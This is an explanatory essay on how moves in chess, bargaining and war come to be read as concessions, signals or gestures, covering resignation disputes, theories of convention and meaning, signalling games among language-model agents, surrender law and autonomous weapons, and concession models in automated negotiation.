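# Recognizing when an opponent's move is a concession, a signal or a gesture

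## How a move comes to mean more than it does

Economists use the term "strategic interaction" for any situation in which one party's result depends on what another party chooses, as in bargaining, board games and diplomacy. A move has direct consequences, such as a lower price or a lost piece, but it also gives the other side something to interpret, and sometimes the interpretation matters more. Economists have treated this mainly as a question about information, and philosophers of language as a question about meaning. Scholars of international relations have asked how states interpret one another's threats and restraint. AI systems now bargain and play against people and one another, so they also have to work out what an opponent meant by a move.

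A dispute at a rapid chess tournament shows how much a move's interpretation can differ from its consequences. In *Fair play and good manners in chess*, the arbiter Tomasz Delega (2020) described a game in which White was slightly ahead in material, but the position was too complicated to promise a win and White had only about a minute and a half left. Black had about eight minutes, thought for two of them, then held out a hand and said "Okay, I won't continue this". White, a bit surprised, shook the hand, took Black to have resigned and reported a win. Black complained only after the pairings for the next round, on finding half a point missing. Black said that White had offered a draw and that Black had accepted.

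Players shake hands on both draws and resignations, so the handshake could not settle which this was. Delega wrote that it "does not mean anything in itself", but thought the spoken words pointed to resignation. The arbiters instead had White reconstruct the position, which Black confirmed, and because it was unclear they changed the result to a draw. A position shows only what a player had reason to do, and what the player probably meant has to be inferred from that. Black had about six minutes to White's ninety seconds and was not clearly losing, so resignation would have been an odd choice. White was short of time and had some reason to offer a draw.

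### Literal effect and meaning

The literal effect of a move is what it changes in the state of the game or deal, apart from anything it communicates. A hand held out over a chessboard has no literal effect, because no piece moves and the clock keeps running. The philosopher H. P. Grice's *Meaning* (1957) illustrates the difference with a policeman who can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving. Standing in the road blocks the car whatever the driver makes of it, but the wave works only if the driver understands that the policeman wants the car to stop.

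A concession is a move in which a party gives up something it values in the other side's favour. A signal is an action a party takes to change what another party believes. A gesture is an action that is meant mainly to express an attitude, such as respect or goodwill, and has little material effect.

One act can be a concession, a signal and a gesture at once. If Black did mean to resign, then by holding out a hand Black conceded the full point, signaled seeing no hope in the position, and showed White a customary courtesy. By Black's own account, however, White made the concession by offering a draw and giving up the chance of a win. The players disagreed about who had conceded anything to whom, and they could not have settled it from a record of the moves.

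The size of a move affects which description fits it best. Grice remarked that if his college stopped his salary altogether, he would accuse it of ruining him. If it cut the salary by two shillings and sixpence, he might accuse it of insulting him, and for some amounts in between he might not know what to say. The small cut is a hostile gesture, because the money is too little to explain why anyone would bother. A large cut can be explained by the money alone, although it may also be an insult.

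### Rules, conventions and intentions

The plainest way for an act to acquire a meaning is by rule. The philosopher John Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, calls such rules constitutive because they create the activity they govern, whereas ordinary regulations only constrain something people were already doing. Their general form is "X counts as Y in context C". Moving a knight to a certain square counts as giving check, and a certain kind of check counts as checkmate. These steps can build on one another, so that sounds count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a contract, and a certain contract as a marriage. Under the chess article on resignation discussed in FIDE's *Questions answers November 2021* (2021), a player who resigns loses, however good their position.

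Such rules work only while people collectively accept them, and Searle allows that people can accept an arrangement without a rule. If a group keeps saying it had better decide nothing until Sally arrives, it has made Sally its boss, though nobody set a procedure for appointing one. The handshake in chess is a similar case. In Chess Stack Exchange's *Game ended with a handshake* (2020), a thread about a similar dispute, one commenter held that shaking hands "does nothing according to the rules". Another answered that players very commonly resign by offering a hand. They can both be right, because common practice can give an act a meaning that the rulebook does not. But the gesture was still ambiguous, since the first commenter had also seen grandmasters offer draws by silently holding out a hand.

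David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) supplied the standard analysis of such practices. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which the parties can match their actions for mutual benefit in several ways and must settle on the same one. The stock example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis defines a regularity in a recurring situation as a convention when everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to conform; when all have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions; and when each prefers that everyone conform, given that at least all but one do. There must also be an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer to follow on the same terms, such as driving on the left in a country that drives on the right. All of this must be common knowledge in the group.

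Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause of Lewis's definition of convention, and some of their objections apply directly to contests. Margaret Gilbert objected to the requirement of general conformity, because a social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes that few members still observe. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention while believing that no alternative exists, as an isolated society might believe of its only language. Robert Sugden pointed to conventions between rivals. When two parties want the same thing and each would lose more by fighting than by giving way, they may settle into a habit in which the one in possession stands firm and the other yields. This habit fails Lewis's definition, because a party that stands firm does not want its rival to do the same. It is still a convention about who concedes, and in a negotiation it could make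 the same retreat look like routine deference from the party expected to yield and like weakness from the party expected to stand firm.

Rules and conventions attach meanings to kinds of act, but Grice wanted to explain what a particular person means on a particular occasion. On his account, to mean something by an act is to intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Intending someone to believe something is not enough. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene intends the detective to draw a conclusion, but means nothing by the handkerchief in Grice's sense, because the plan depends on the detective not noticing the intention. Nor is it enough for the intention to be open. If I show Mr. X a photograph of his wife with another man, it can convince him whatever he thinks I intend. If I draw the scene instead, the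 drawing persuades him only if he takes me to be informing him and not just doodling. Grice added that the recognition must give the audience a reason to respond, and not merely trigger a response.

Intention explains why the same act can be an insult from one person and not from another. At the 2023 World Rapid Championship, the Polish grandmaster Jan-Krzysztof Duda refused to shake hands with the Russian Denis Khismatullin. Levin, in *Polish Number 1 Refuses Handshake With Russian GM In World Rapid Championship*, called the handshake "the sign of respect before and after a game". When the grandmaster Nodirbek Yakubboev declined Vaishali Rameshbabu's hand at a later tournament, an article carried by the European Chess Union (2025) told arbiters to ask whether such a refusal came from genuine values or masked an intent to humiliate. It concluded that Yakubboev had meant no offence, though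 an observer who knew only the convention would have taken his refusal as an insult. ChessBase's *The rejected handshake furor* noted that some people will not or may not touch members of the opposite sex.

### Uptake and common knowledge

People can intend to communicate something and not be understood. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the word "uptake" for the audience's recognition of what an act was meant to be, such as an offer rather than a joke. Uptake doesn't require agreement, since a buyer can recognise an offer and turn it down. Austin held that acts such as promising and warning depend on uptake to succeed. William Alston disagreed, arguing that if I ask you for a towel and you don't hear me, I have still asked, even though my purpose failed. In a contest, the choice between these views can decide who has won. If Black meant to accept a draw and White took the act as a resignation,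 Austin's view suggests that Black never accepted the draw, while Alston's suggests that Black may have accepted it and been misunderstood.

Delega advised players to be sure of the opponent's intention before shaking hands, but he admitted that asking has a drawback. He once held out his hand to a teenage opponent, intending to resign, and the boy asked "do you resign" loudly enough for the whole hall to hear. Asking let the boy confirm what Delega meant, but it spoiled the courtesy and left Delega feeling "very confused".

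Even when the parties understand a move correctly, they may lack what they need to act on it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge, which each member of a group has, from common knowledge, which each member also knows the others have, knows that they know the others have, and so on without end. Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while thinking that nobody else does. Once one of them says so aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, although no one has learned anything new about the instructor. Similarly, a waiter who has spilled gravy on a guest's gown says "It was my fault", which both already know, so that the guest knows that the waiter knows it.

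Conventions need common knowledge because each party's reason to follow one depends on what they expect the other to do, and the other's reason depends on their expectations in turn. It is doubtful that real people satisfy this endless series of conditions, and Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have criticised Lewis for requiring it. In everyday life, people rely instead on a public event that nobody present can miss. Saying "I resign" in a clear voice serves this purpose much better than silently holding out a hand.

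### Lewis's smallest signalling game

Lewis also built a model in which signals start with no meaning. His illustration was the sexton who hangs lanterns in a belfry to tell Paul Revere whether the British are coming by land or by sea. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) gives the general form. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses a response. Each state has exactly one right response, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

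The smallest version has two equally likely states, two signals, A and B, and two responses. The sender and the receiver each have four possible strategies, and the average payoff to each player is as follows.

| Sender | A→1, B→2 | A→2, B→1 | always response 1 | always response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 1→A, state 2→B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| state 1→B, state 2→A | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
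| always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairings earn the full payoff, and they differ only in which signal stands for which state. Lewis called them signalling systems. A player who abandons one while the other player keeps to it earns less, so either code sustains itself once established. Signal A is no better suited to state 1 than to state 2. Two players who follow opposite codes earn 0, which is less than the ½ they would get if the receiver ignored the signal.

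A receiver who has never met the sender can't work out the code from the signal alone. Let *q* be the receiver's estimate of the probability that the sender uses the code in the table's top row. When A arrives, the probability of state 1 is ½*q* divided by ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which equals *q*. If the receiver thinks the codes are equally likely, *q* is ½ and the signal doesn't change the odds on the state. The receiver needs information from another source, such as an agreement or past dealings.

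Past dealings can be enough to give a move meaning, even among creatures that don't reason. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts that Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge, and that Skyrms replaced this assumption with natural selection or simple learning. Skyrms reports that when the states are equally likely, almost every starting mixture of strategies evolves into one code or the other. When the states are not equally likely, a population can get stuck with senders who ignore the state and receivers who ignore the signal. If one state holds nine times in ten, a receiver that always responds to that state already succeeds 90% of the time, so it has little to gain from attending to signals. Similarly, a party that rarely meets a sincere gesture loses little, on average, by ignoring all gestures.

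The model also assumes that sender and receiver want the same thing. Opponents often do not, so the receiver has to work out whether the sender is lying as well as which code applies. This is why costly signals, which an insincere sender would lose too much by sending, matter in bargaining and war.

### Agents that learn from results

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, chooses actions as well as words. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game, close to Lewis's smallest one, played by such agents. The sender sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for the receiver, who guesses the animal. The players also have safer options that don't depend on the light. In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro, as sender, used "light on" for the cat, but GPT-5.2, as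 receiver, reasoned that the natural convention was "light on" for the dog. Each treated one of two equally good codes as the obvious one, much as Burge's islanders do with their language.

Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with a copy of itself because it chose the same code every time. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves. A model playing its own copy is in a similar position, and its code works without an outsider taking part.

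Training on results alone widens the gap between what a move does and what it means to a human opponent. An agent rewarded with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss learns to repeat the moves that led to wins. If two moves lead to the same positions and the same replies, they earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to learn that a human opponent would take one of them as an insult. Agents can also earn rewards while misunderstanding each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), agents in separate environments shared only a signal and a reward, and learned to coordinate without interpreting the signals alike.

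This is only a tendency. When a gesture changes how opponents play, its meaning has some effect on the reward, and a language model has in any case been trained on a lot of text about handshakes before its first game. Repeated play can also create new codes. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language-model agents invented codes in Lewis's signaling game, and the results depended on what each agent could remember from earlier rounds.

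Such an agent may still not learn meaning in Grice's sense. Grice observed that people who see a man put on a tail coat conclude that he is going to a dance, but the coat does not mean that he is going in the way a remark would. An agent could similarly learn that an outstretched hand usually comes just before a win. It would then make White's mistake whenever an opponent held out a hand to agree a draw.

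## Resignation and surrender

A written rule can define what a resignation does and still leave people unsure whether a player has resigned. Article 5.1.2 of the Laws of Chess, which the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2022), has applied since January 2023, begins "The game is lost by the player who declares he/she resigns". The declaration ends the game at once, but the result is a draw if the opponent could not give checkmate by any possible series of legal moves. Unlike a draw by agreement, a resignation does not need the opponent's consent.

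The Laws do not specify how a player must declare resignation. FIDE's *Arbiters Manual 2025* (2025) lists the usual ways: pausing the clock, announcing the resignation, knocking over the king, reaching out a hand, and signing the score sheets. It warns that all of them are "capable of being misinterpreted", so the situation has to be clarified. FIDE's *Arbiters' Manual* (2024) explains that all such comments are advice from experienced arbiters and have no legal force. *The FIDE Arbiters' Manual 2013* had already called these ways of resigning "dangerous".

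Most of these acts have another use. A player may pause the clock to call the arbiter, for instance when there is no spare queen for a promoted pawn. Two signed score sheets can record any result, and a handshake can seal a draw, as in the dispute that Delega described. A king that falls by accident is only a displaced piece, which the player must put back on their own clock. FIDE has largely avoided the question of intention for touched pieces. A player who touches a piece must normally move it, unless the contact was clearly accidental or the player first announced an adjustment. A similar rule for toppled kings would be simple to apply, but a clumsy player could lose the game by knocking one over.

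### A toppled king and a bare king

At a small tournament in the American Midwest, a player from Mongolia who had lived in the United States for a year was a queen ahead as White, but made a slip that let Black force a draw by perpetual check. Black gave the first check and offered a draw. White played on for a couple of moves, then knocked the king over and stormed out without a word while the clock ran. Black asked the tournament director whether that was a resignation. The director said it could be read that way, but that Black would have to report the result. Black reported a win. White learned of the loss when the organisers came to hand out prizes, and protested. White had apparently meant to accept the draw.

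Among players who know the custom, toppling the king means resignation, and White had let the draw offer lapse by playing on. But White could count on at least half a point and so had no reason to resign, and a player new to the country might have picked up the gesture without learning exactly what it meant. American tournaments have their own rulebook, but FIDE's wording would have left the same doubt about whether a player who silently knocks over a king "declares" anything. The manual's advice to clarify would have been awkward to follow, because if the director had run after White to ask, White would have discovered the mistake and come back to secure the draw, which would have changed the result.

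In other cases everyone understands the act, but its effect is unclear. Escafre (2021), in *Questions & Answers n. 4, November 2021*, answered a question about such a case from the arbiter Elena Polovina. White has only a king, Black has a king and a queen, and Black resigns. Polovina asked him to imagine that the players were children, so that nobody would suspect cheating. The article then in force gave the win to "the player whose opponent declares he resigns" and made no exception, so on a literal reading White would win even though a lone king cannot give checkmate.

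Escafre ruled the game a draw. Under the preface to the Laws, arbiters should settle cases the Laws don't cover by looking at similar ones. If Black had run out of time in this position, the result would have been a draw, because White could not give checkmate. The same idea applies to positions in which neither side can win, and to games that a player would otherwise forfeit for repeated illegal moves. FIDE's rules commission decided to reword the article, and the present exception followed. In terms of Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C", the commission narrowed the context in which resigning counts as a loss, without changing the act of resigning.

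The exception is narrow. A player who resigns with a queen against a king and a single pawn still loses, because the pawn could in principle promote and help give checkmate. The wording may change again. In August 2026 the council of FIDE (2026) sent a new draft of the Laws to a working group for further discussion, and its published decisions up to late November do not show that it adopted the draft.

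### Programs that resign

Game programs avoid the ambiguity of gestures by making resignation a separate command. In the Go Text Protocol, a common standard for connecting Go programs, a program answers a request for a move with a point on the board, "pass" or "resign". Websites for human players provide a resign button, and many ask the player to confirm. Nothing else counts as resigning, so a player who types "well played" and walks away is still in the game until the clock runs out.

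A program that can resign by command still has to decide when to do so. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without records of human games, resigned when its estimates of the likely result for the current position and for its best next move both fell below a threshold. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues described how they tested this rule. They turned resignation off in a tenth of the training games and played those games to the end to measure how often a side that would have resigned could have won. They kept that share below 5%. The aim was to save computing time on lost games, and no part of the method dealt with how an opponent would interpret a resignation.

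Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Resign at the Right Time in a Game of Shogi?*, looked for resignation thresholds suited to players of different strength in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They had a strong shogi program play itself 300 times at each of four skill levels, and at the lower levels it chose moves other than its best more often. At first the program resigned only when the other side's chance of winning reached 99.99%. The researchers then set the threshold slightly above the largest advantage that a player had held and still lost, reasoning that if nobody loses from a bigger lead, the other side may as well resign.

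| Skill level | Threshold (program's score) | Average moves before | Average moves after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 850 | 165.66 | 110 |
| 15 | 2,950 | 141.18 | 112 |
| 10 | 6,450 | 133.97 | 116 |
| 5 | 9,999 | 121.17 | 121 |

The threshold cut about a third of the moves at the highest level and almost none at the lowest. Weaker players throw away large leads, so a player losing to one has good reason to continue. A deficit of 850 points is hopeless against the strongest version but far from hopeless against the weakest, so the right moment to resign depends partly on how strong the opponent seems.

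The evidence that the program resigned at the right time is weaker than the evidence that it saved moves. Pan and colleagues found that some losers had been far ahead before they blundered, and argued that the threshold should assume play without errors. In such cases, a player following the rule could resign a game they would have won. They also compared the new game lengths with the average of 115 moves in games between human masters, but two sets of games can have the same average length even if the players resign in quite different positions.

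Neither program had to recognise a resignation by someone else. A player decides whether to resign by judging the position, but recognises an opponent's resignation by interpreting something the opponent did. A program could therefore time its own resignations perfectly and still fail to recognise a hand held out across the board as a resignation. A website recognises every click on the resign button without evaluating any position.

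The position can still help arbiters decide what a player meant, as it did in the handshake dispute. It would also have supported the Mongolian player, who had a draw available. But it would have misled an arbiter in Polovina's imaginary example, where a child resigns despite having an extra queen. A clear declaration should therefore outweigh anything the position suggests.

### The law of surrender

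Much like resignation, surrender in war is a recognised act that immediately changes a person's status. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. But no arbiter can restore the earlier position after a mistake.

The main legal text on surrender in war is Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The ban applies if the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that the person is out of the fight, so a soldier cannot avoid the duty by not looking. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

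Article 37 protects surrender from abuse by the side offering it. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting the adversary to trust in a legal protection while intending to betray that trust. Feigned surrender is one of the article's examples. Camouflage, decoys and false information remain lawful because they do not exploit the enemy's willingness to obey the law.

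Surrender saves the lives of those who give up and of soldiers on the winning side, who would otherwise have to keep fighting. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) adds that the practice survives only while each side expects the other to respect it. Troops who lower their guard for a white flag and come under fire are unlikely to respect the next one.

### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

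Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Much of the debate about them concerns whether they can tell soldiers from civilians. Sparrow assumed that in some kinds of warfare they can, and asked whether they could also tell when a soldier has surrendered. He treated this as a question of ethics and left the legal question to others.

His argument starts from the duty not to attack people who have surrendered. He then argues that recognising what people are doing is harder than detecting them. A machine may find enemy soldiers by looking for body-sized heat signatures close to radar reflections typical of a firearm. To notice a surrender, it must also see that those soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands, often through smoke and in bad light.

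The signs of surrender differ between countries and between kinds of unit. A tank crew turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out on top of the vehicle. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag, or its crew announces the surrender by underwater telephone. Two armies may also understand the conventions differently.

Sparrow concluded from this variety that recognising surrender is fundamentally a matter of recognising three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, to signal this so that others perceive it, and to make the signal so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third intention is needed because surrender is performative in Austin's sense, as promising is, so a soldier who really intends to stop fighting surrenders by indicating surrender. Human beings are very good at reading such intentions,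 and Sparrow thought that even approaching this ability would be extremely hard for a machine.

Perfidy makes surrender even harder to recognise. An autonomous weapon that spared everyone who raised their hands would be easy to fool, since soldiers could pretend to surrender whenever it approached and resume fighting when it left. It might detect the trick if they opened fire at once. But before attacking the same unit during a second apparent surrender, it would have to determine with confidence that both surrenders were false.

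Sparrow offered three standards for how well a machine must recognize surrender: the actual performance of soldiers in the field, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Someone who cares only about reducing the harm of war should accept the first, because a machine that matches soldiers makes nothing worse. Someone who thinks that each surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked will want at least the second. Sparrow did not choose between them, but he doubted that machines would meet even the lowest standard soon.

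Sparrow's last step concerns the time between launch and impact, which can be up to forty minutes for a heavy torpedo. If the target ship surrenders in that time and the torpedo sinks it anyway, he regarded this as a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired could check for signs of surrender beforehand. He described a weapon used in this way as being on a "tight leash". An underwater vehicle that hunts all military shipping across a wide area is on a "long leash". It may meet a ship that surrendered long after launch. No human will have checked that ship for signs of surrender, and the machine cannot do so.

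Sparrow was unsure whether using a weapon on a long leash is always wrong. Its commander could accept responsibility for a small risk of hitting a surrendered target. But Sparrow suggested that the commander may owe a duty to take precautions to each individual under attack, which a favourable estimate made before launch would not satisfy. Using such a weapon may also be close to ordering that there be no survivors, if troops who want to give up have no way of doing so. He compared these weapons with mines and found the comparison inconclusive, because a treaty bans anti-personnel mines but some anti-tank and naval mines remain lawful, although they cannot recognise surrender either.

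Sparrow also considered ways around the problem. A human could approve every attack, but the weapon would then be useless where communications fail, and it would no longer be autonomous. Restricting it to targets such as submerged submarines would work better but would rule out most of its military uses. His most interesting proposal is a "surrender beacon", a device that emits an agreed signal on an agreed frequency. It would be the military counterpart of a resign command, with the same limitation: it would be sufficient only if no other form of surrender counted, and a soldier who had lost the beacon could then raise both hands and still be a target. Ships and armoured vehicles might carry beacons, but Sparrow thought it wildly implausible that insurgents and irregular militias would equip their members with them.

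### Wood's defence

Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) rejects the claim that machines must read minds to recognise surrender. Article 41 protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so soldiers who want protection have to make that intention plain, and the other side has no duty to guess it. Wood cites the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary on the Protocol, which lists recognised signs such as laying down arms and raising the hands, hoisting a white flag, or saying so. Wood argues that machines can reliably recognise patterns like these and that some autonomous weapons already do.

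This is a good answer to part of Sparrow's argument. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2015, so his premise about perception is weaker. The law also requires surrender to be clearly expressed, so a machine has much less need to infer the intentions Sparrow described. The third of these was the soldier's intention to signal so plainly that only a negligent enemy could miss it. If the soldier succeeds, a machine that recognises the public sign doesn't need to infer the thought behind it.

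Context still makes some surrenders hard to recognize. Wood gives waggling the wings as the way an aircraft signals surrender, while Sparrow wrote that no widely agreed method of surrender existed in air-to-air combat. A pilot and a weapon's programmer could disagree about whether a signal exists, just as these two specialists do.

On feigned surrender, Wood points out that the recognised signs usually leave the soldier unable to do harm. A soldier who has put down a rifle cannot fire it, and one who waves a white flag while still shooting has no protection. A machine can therefore check what people do instead of judging whether they are sincere. This removes much of the difficulty that perfidy creates, though a soldier could still hide a grenade, or a companion under cover could open fire.

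Wood argues more broadly that the law governs how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves. Courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an infantryman clearing a trench has to notice more than a pilot overhead. A weapon with poor sensors may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Wood gives the example of an enemy command centre that a commander could destroy with either a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and, less reliably, guns. The drone would kill all the soldiers and perhaps three to five civilians, some because it mistakes a mop for a rifle. Since the bomb would kill more civilians, Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone and may even be obliged to.

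Wood's drone example is less convincing about surrender than about civilians. Wood accepts that a combat system must be able to recognise and respond to an expressed intention to surrender, but the drone in the example can recognise only uniforms and guns. A bomb cannot detect raised hands either, but it explodes once, whereas the drone keeps attacking after the first shots, when some of the soldiers have had time to surrender. In Sparrow's terms, the comparison with a bomb suits a weapon on a tight leash, and it weakens the longer the weapon keeps choosing targets.

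Sparrow and Wood partly agree on the practical question. Sparrow did not call for a general ban, and he accepted autonomous weapons for targets that rarely or never surrender. Wood opposes a general ban but warns that a weapon without limits on time and area could endanger large regions. They disagree mainly about weapons that hunt people, which are now in use. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said of the selected area, "we know everything will be dead". A soldier in that area who wanted to surrender would have had little chance.

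States have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) regretted that a United Nations conference on conventional weapons in November 2026 failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them. According to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference committed itself to developing regulations by 2028, but Russia's opposition had weakened the wording. Two weeks later, the ICRC's blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons directed at people.

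### Missed surrenders and false ones

Anyone judging whether an opponent has surrendered or resigned can miss a real resignation or surrender or accept a false one, and which mistake is worse depends on the contest. In chess, missing a resignation does little harm, because the opponent can repeat it more clearly. Wrongly accepting one can take half a point or more from a player who never meant to resign. A cautious chess program should therefore keep playing until the resignation is unmistakable.

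In war, the same caution would lead attackers to miss real surrenders and kill people who have stopped fighting and whom the law protects. It would also teach other soldiers that giving up is no safer than fighting on, so more people would die on both sides. Accepting a false surrender can be deadly too, when it exposes the soldiers who come forward to take prisoners, and it lets enemies escape who may kill later. Some of that danger disappears when the attacker is a machine. If no human has to leave cover, the attacker may lose only the machine and the chance to attack. This is a reason to make an autonomous weapon accept doubtful surrenders more readily than a frightened soldier would. The weapon could also send back a recording, as Sparrow suggested, so that people could recognise and punish perfidy afterwards.

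Being fooled would do more harm if the enemy learned to exploit such a weapon. Even then, the weapon might be worth having, since Sparrow thought a weapon that made troops stop firing just by staying overhead would be of real military use.

A machine that cannot take prisoners creates a further difficulty, which Sparrow credited to the Australian defence scientist Shane Dunn. If soldiers surrender to a drone and no human unit is near enough to take them into custody, Sparrow thought they would be entitled, after a reasonable time, to pick up their weapons and rejoin the war. To the other side this would look like perfidy, even though they had deceived nobody. Sparrow feared that armies would then suspect every surrender to a machine, including the real ones.

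## Concessions in bargaining

Bargainers usually make concessions one offer at a time, and there is no fixed list of acts that count as concessions. A price cut is an obvious case. A seller who adds free training for a machine the buyer already knows how to use also gives something up, but the buyer gains nothing. To classify such moves, an observer has to know how much each side values what has changed, and each side normally knows only its own valuations.

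Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov, in *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies* (2011), defined a concession by comparing a party's new offer with its previous one. Each side gives every possible deal a utility between 0 and 1 for how much it values the deal. ΔS is the change in the mover's own utility from the old offer to the new one, and ΔO is the change in the other side's. The move is a concession if ΔS < 0 and ΔO ≥ 0. Because ΔO can be zero, the free training qualifies even if the other side gains nothing from it. Hindriks and colleagues allowed this, reasoning that a bargainer who has given up some of its own resources can claim to have conceded.

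The other combinations of ΔS and ΔO give five more classes of move.

| Move | Mover's utility (ΔS) | Other side's utility (ΔO) |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | falls | rises or stays the same |
| Selfish | rises | falls or stays the same |
| Fortunate | rises | rises |
| Unfortunate | falls or stays the same | falls |
| Nice | stays the same | rises |
| Silent | stays the same | stays the same |

Every move belongs to exactly one class, although analysts can treat very small changes in utility as no change, so that a move that lowers the mover's utility by 0.005 counts as nice. A seller makes a nice move by swapping one term for another that is no worse for itself and better for the buyer, and some researchers advise trying this before conceding anything. A silent move is usually a repeated offer. A party can make a selfish move in protest, taking something back to show that it disliked the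 other side's last offer.

### A concession that makes the offer worse

Suppose a seller and a buyer are negotiating over price and delivery date, and each gives the two issues equal weight. The seller first asks for $9,600 with delivery in week 8, then offers $9,400 with delivery in week 6. The earlier date means overtime for the seller's staff but doesn't help the buyer, who has nowhere to store early goods.

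| | Seller, old offer | Seller, new offer | Buyer, old offer | Buyer, new offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for price | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Score for delivery | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Utility (average) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The seller's utility falls by 0.15 and the buyer's by 0.05, so the move is unfortunate. The price cut alone would have been a concession worth 0.05 to the buyer, but the new date lowers the buyer's utility by 0.10. If the seller now goes back to week 8 and keeps the lower price, its utility rises to 0.75 and the buyer's to 0.45, so that move is fortunate.

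The buyer sees only that the new offer is worse. Without knowing the seller's utilities, the buyer can't tell an unfortunate move from a selfish one, and may mistake an attempt at generosity for a protest. The seller knows what it gave up and will probably expect something in return, so the buyer's refusal to move may look like stubbornness to the seller.

The buyer could clear this up by saying something like "your last bid is actually worse than your previous bid". *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) gives this remark as an example of the feedback people sometimes offer. But bargainers are often reluctant to reveal their preferences because they fear the other side will exploit them.

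In a case study by Howard Raiffa, a police union and New York City disagreed about almost everything except the police commissioner, whom both wanted to fire. If either side had given way on that point, both would have lost. Hindriks and colleagues report that in earlier experiments people made some unfortunate moves of this kind, but fewer than ABMP, a negotiating program that calculates its concessions from its own utilities alone.

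### How a program learns preferences from offers

A program that can't ask what its opponent wants can try to infer it from the opponent's offers. Hindriks and Tykhonov built an opponent model, which keeps a running estimate of the other side's preferences. It updates the estimate using Bayes' rule, which makes a hypothesis more probable the better it predicted the evidence. A negotiation typically takes only 5 to 30 moves, so the model has little evidence to learn from.

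The model treats the opponent's utility as a weighted sum of scores, one for each issue. Each score is between 0 and 1, and the weights reflect the issues' importance and add up to 1. A hypothesis consists of a ranking of the issues by importance and, for each issue, a curve that turns its possible values into scores. The curve may slope upward, as for a seller's price, slope downward, or rise to a peak and fall again, as for a buyer who wants a particular quantity. The ranking determines the weights. With two issues, the more important one gets ⅔ and the other ⅓.

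Unless the program knows something about the opponent beforehand, all hypotheses start out equally probable. To test them against a bid, the program needs to know what the bid is worth to the opponent, which is the very thing it is trying to learn. Hindriks and Tykhonov got around this by assuming that the opponent opens with its favourite deal and then concedes steadily, so that its bid at time *t* is worth about 1 − 0.05*t* to it. If a hypothesis *h* assigns the bid a utility of *u*, the probability of the bid under *h* is proportional to

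exp(−(*u* − (1 − 0.05*t*))² / 2σ²).

The spread σ measures the program's uncertainty about the opponent's pace. The program multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by this figure and rescales the results so they add to 1.

A seller's program might need to estimate whether a buyer cares more about price or delivery. The buyer opens by asking for the ideal price and the ideal date. This bid is worth 1 under either hypothesis, so it gives no evidence about priorities. At time 4 the buyer still demands the ideal price but accepts a date with a score of only 0.4. The program predicts a bid worth 0.80. If price matters more, the bid is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.80, as predicted. If delivery matters more, it is worth ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.4 = 0.60. With σ set at 0.1, the bid is about 7.4 times as probable under the first hypothesis, so this bid alone raises the probability that price matters more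 from 50% to 88%.

The program then searches for the counteroffer with the highest estimated utility for the buyer that doesn't lower its own utility. This is a nice move, and the program concedes a fixed amount only when it can't find one. Hindriks and Tykhonov tested this in a negotiation with four issues and 810,000 possible deals. A dealer using the model reached a utility of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the Trade-Off strategy and 0.64 for ABMP. The buyer got 0.76, 0.77 and 0.56 respectively, so the dealer did better than with Trade-Off while the buyer did almost as well.

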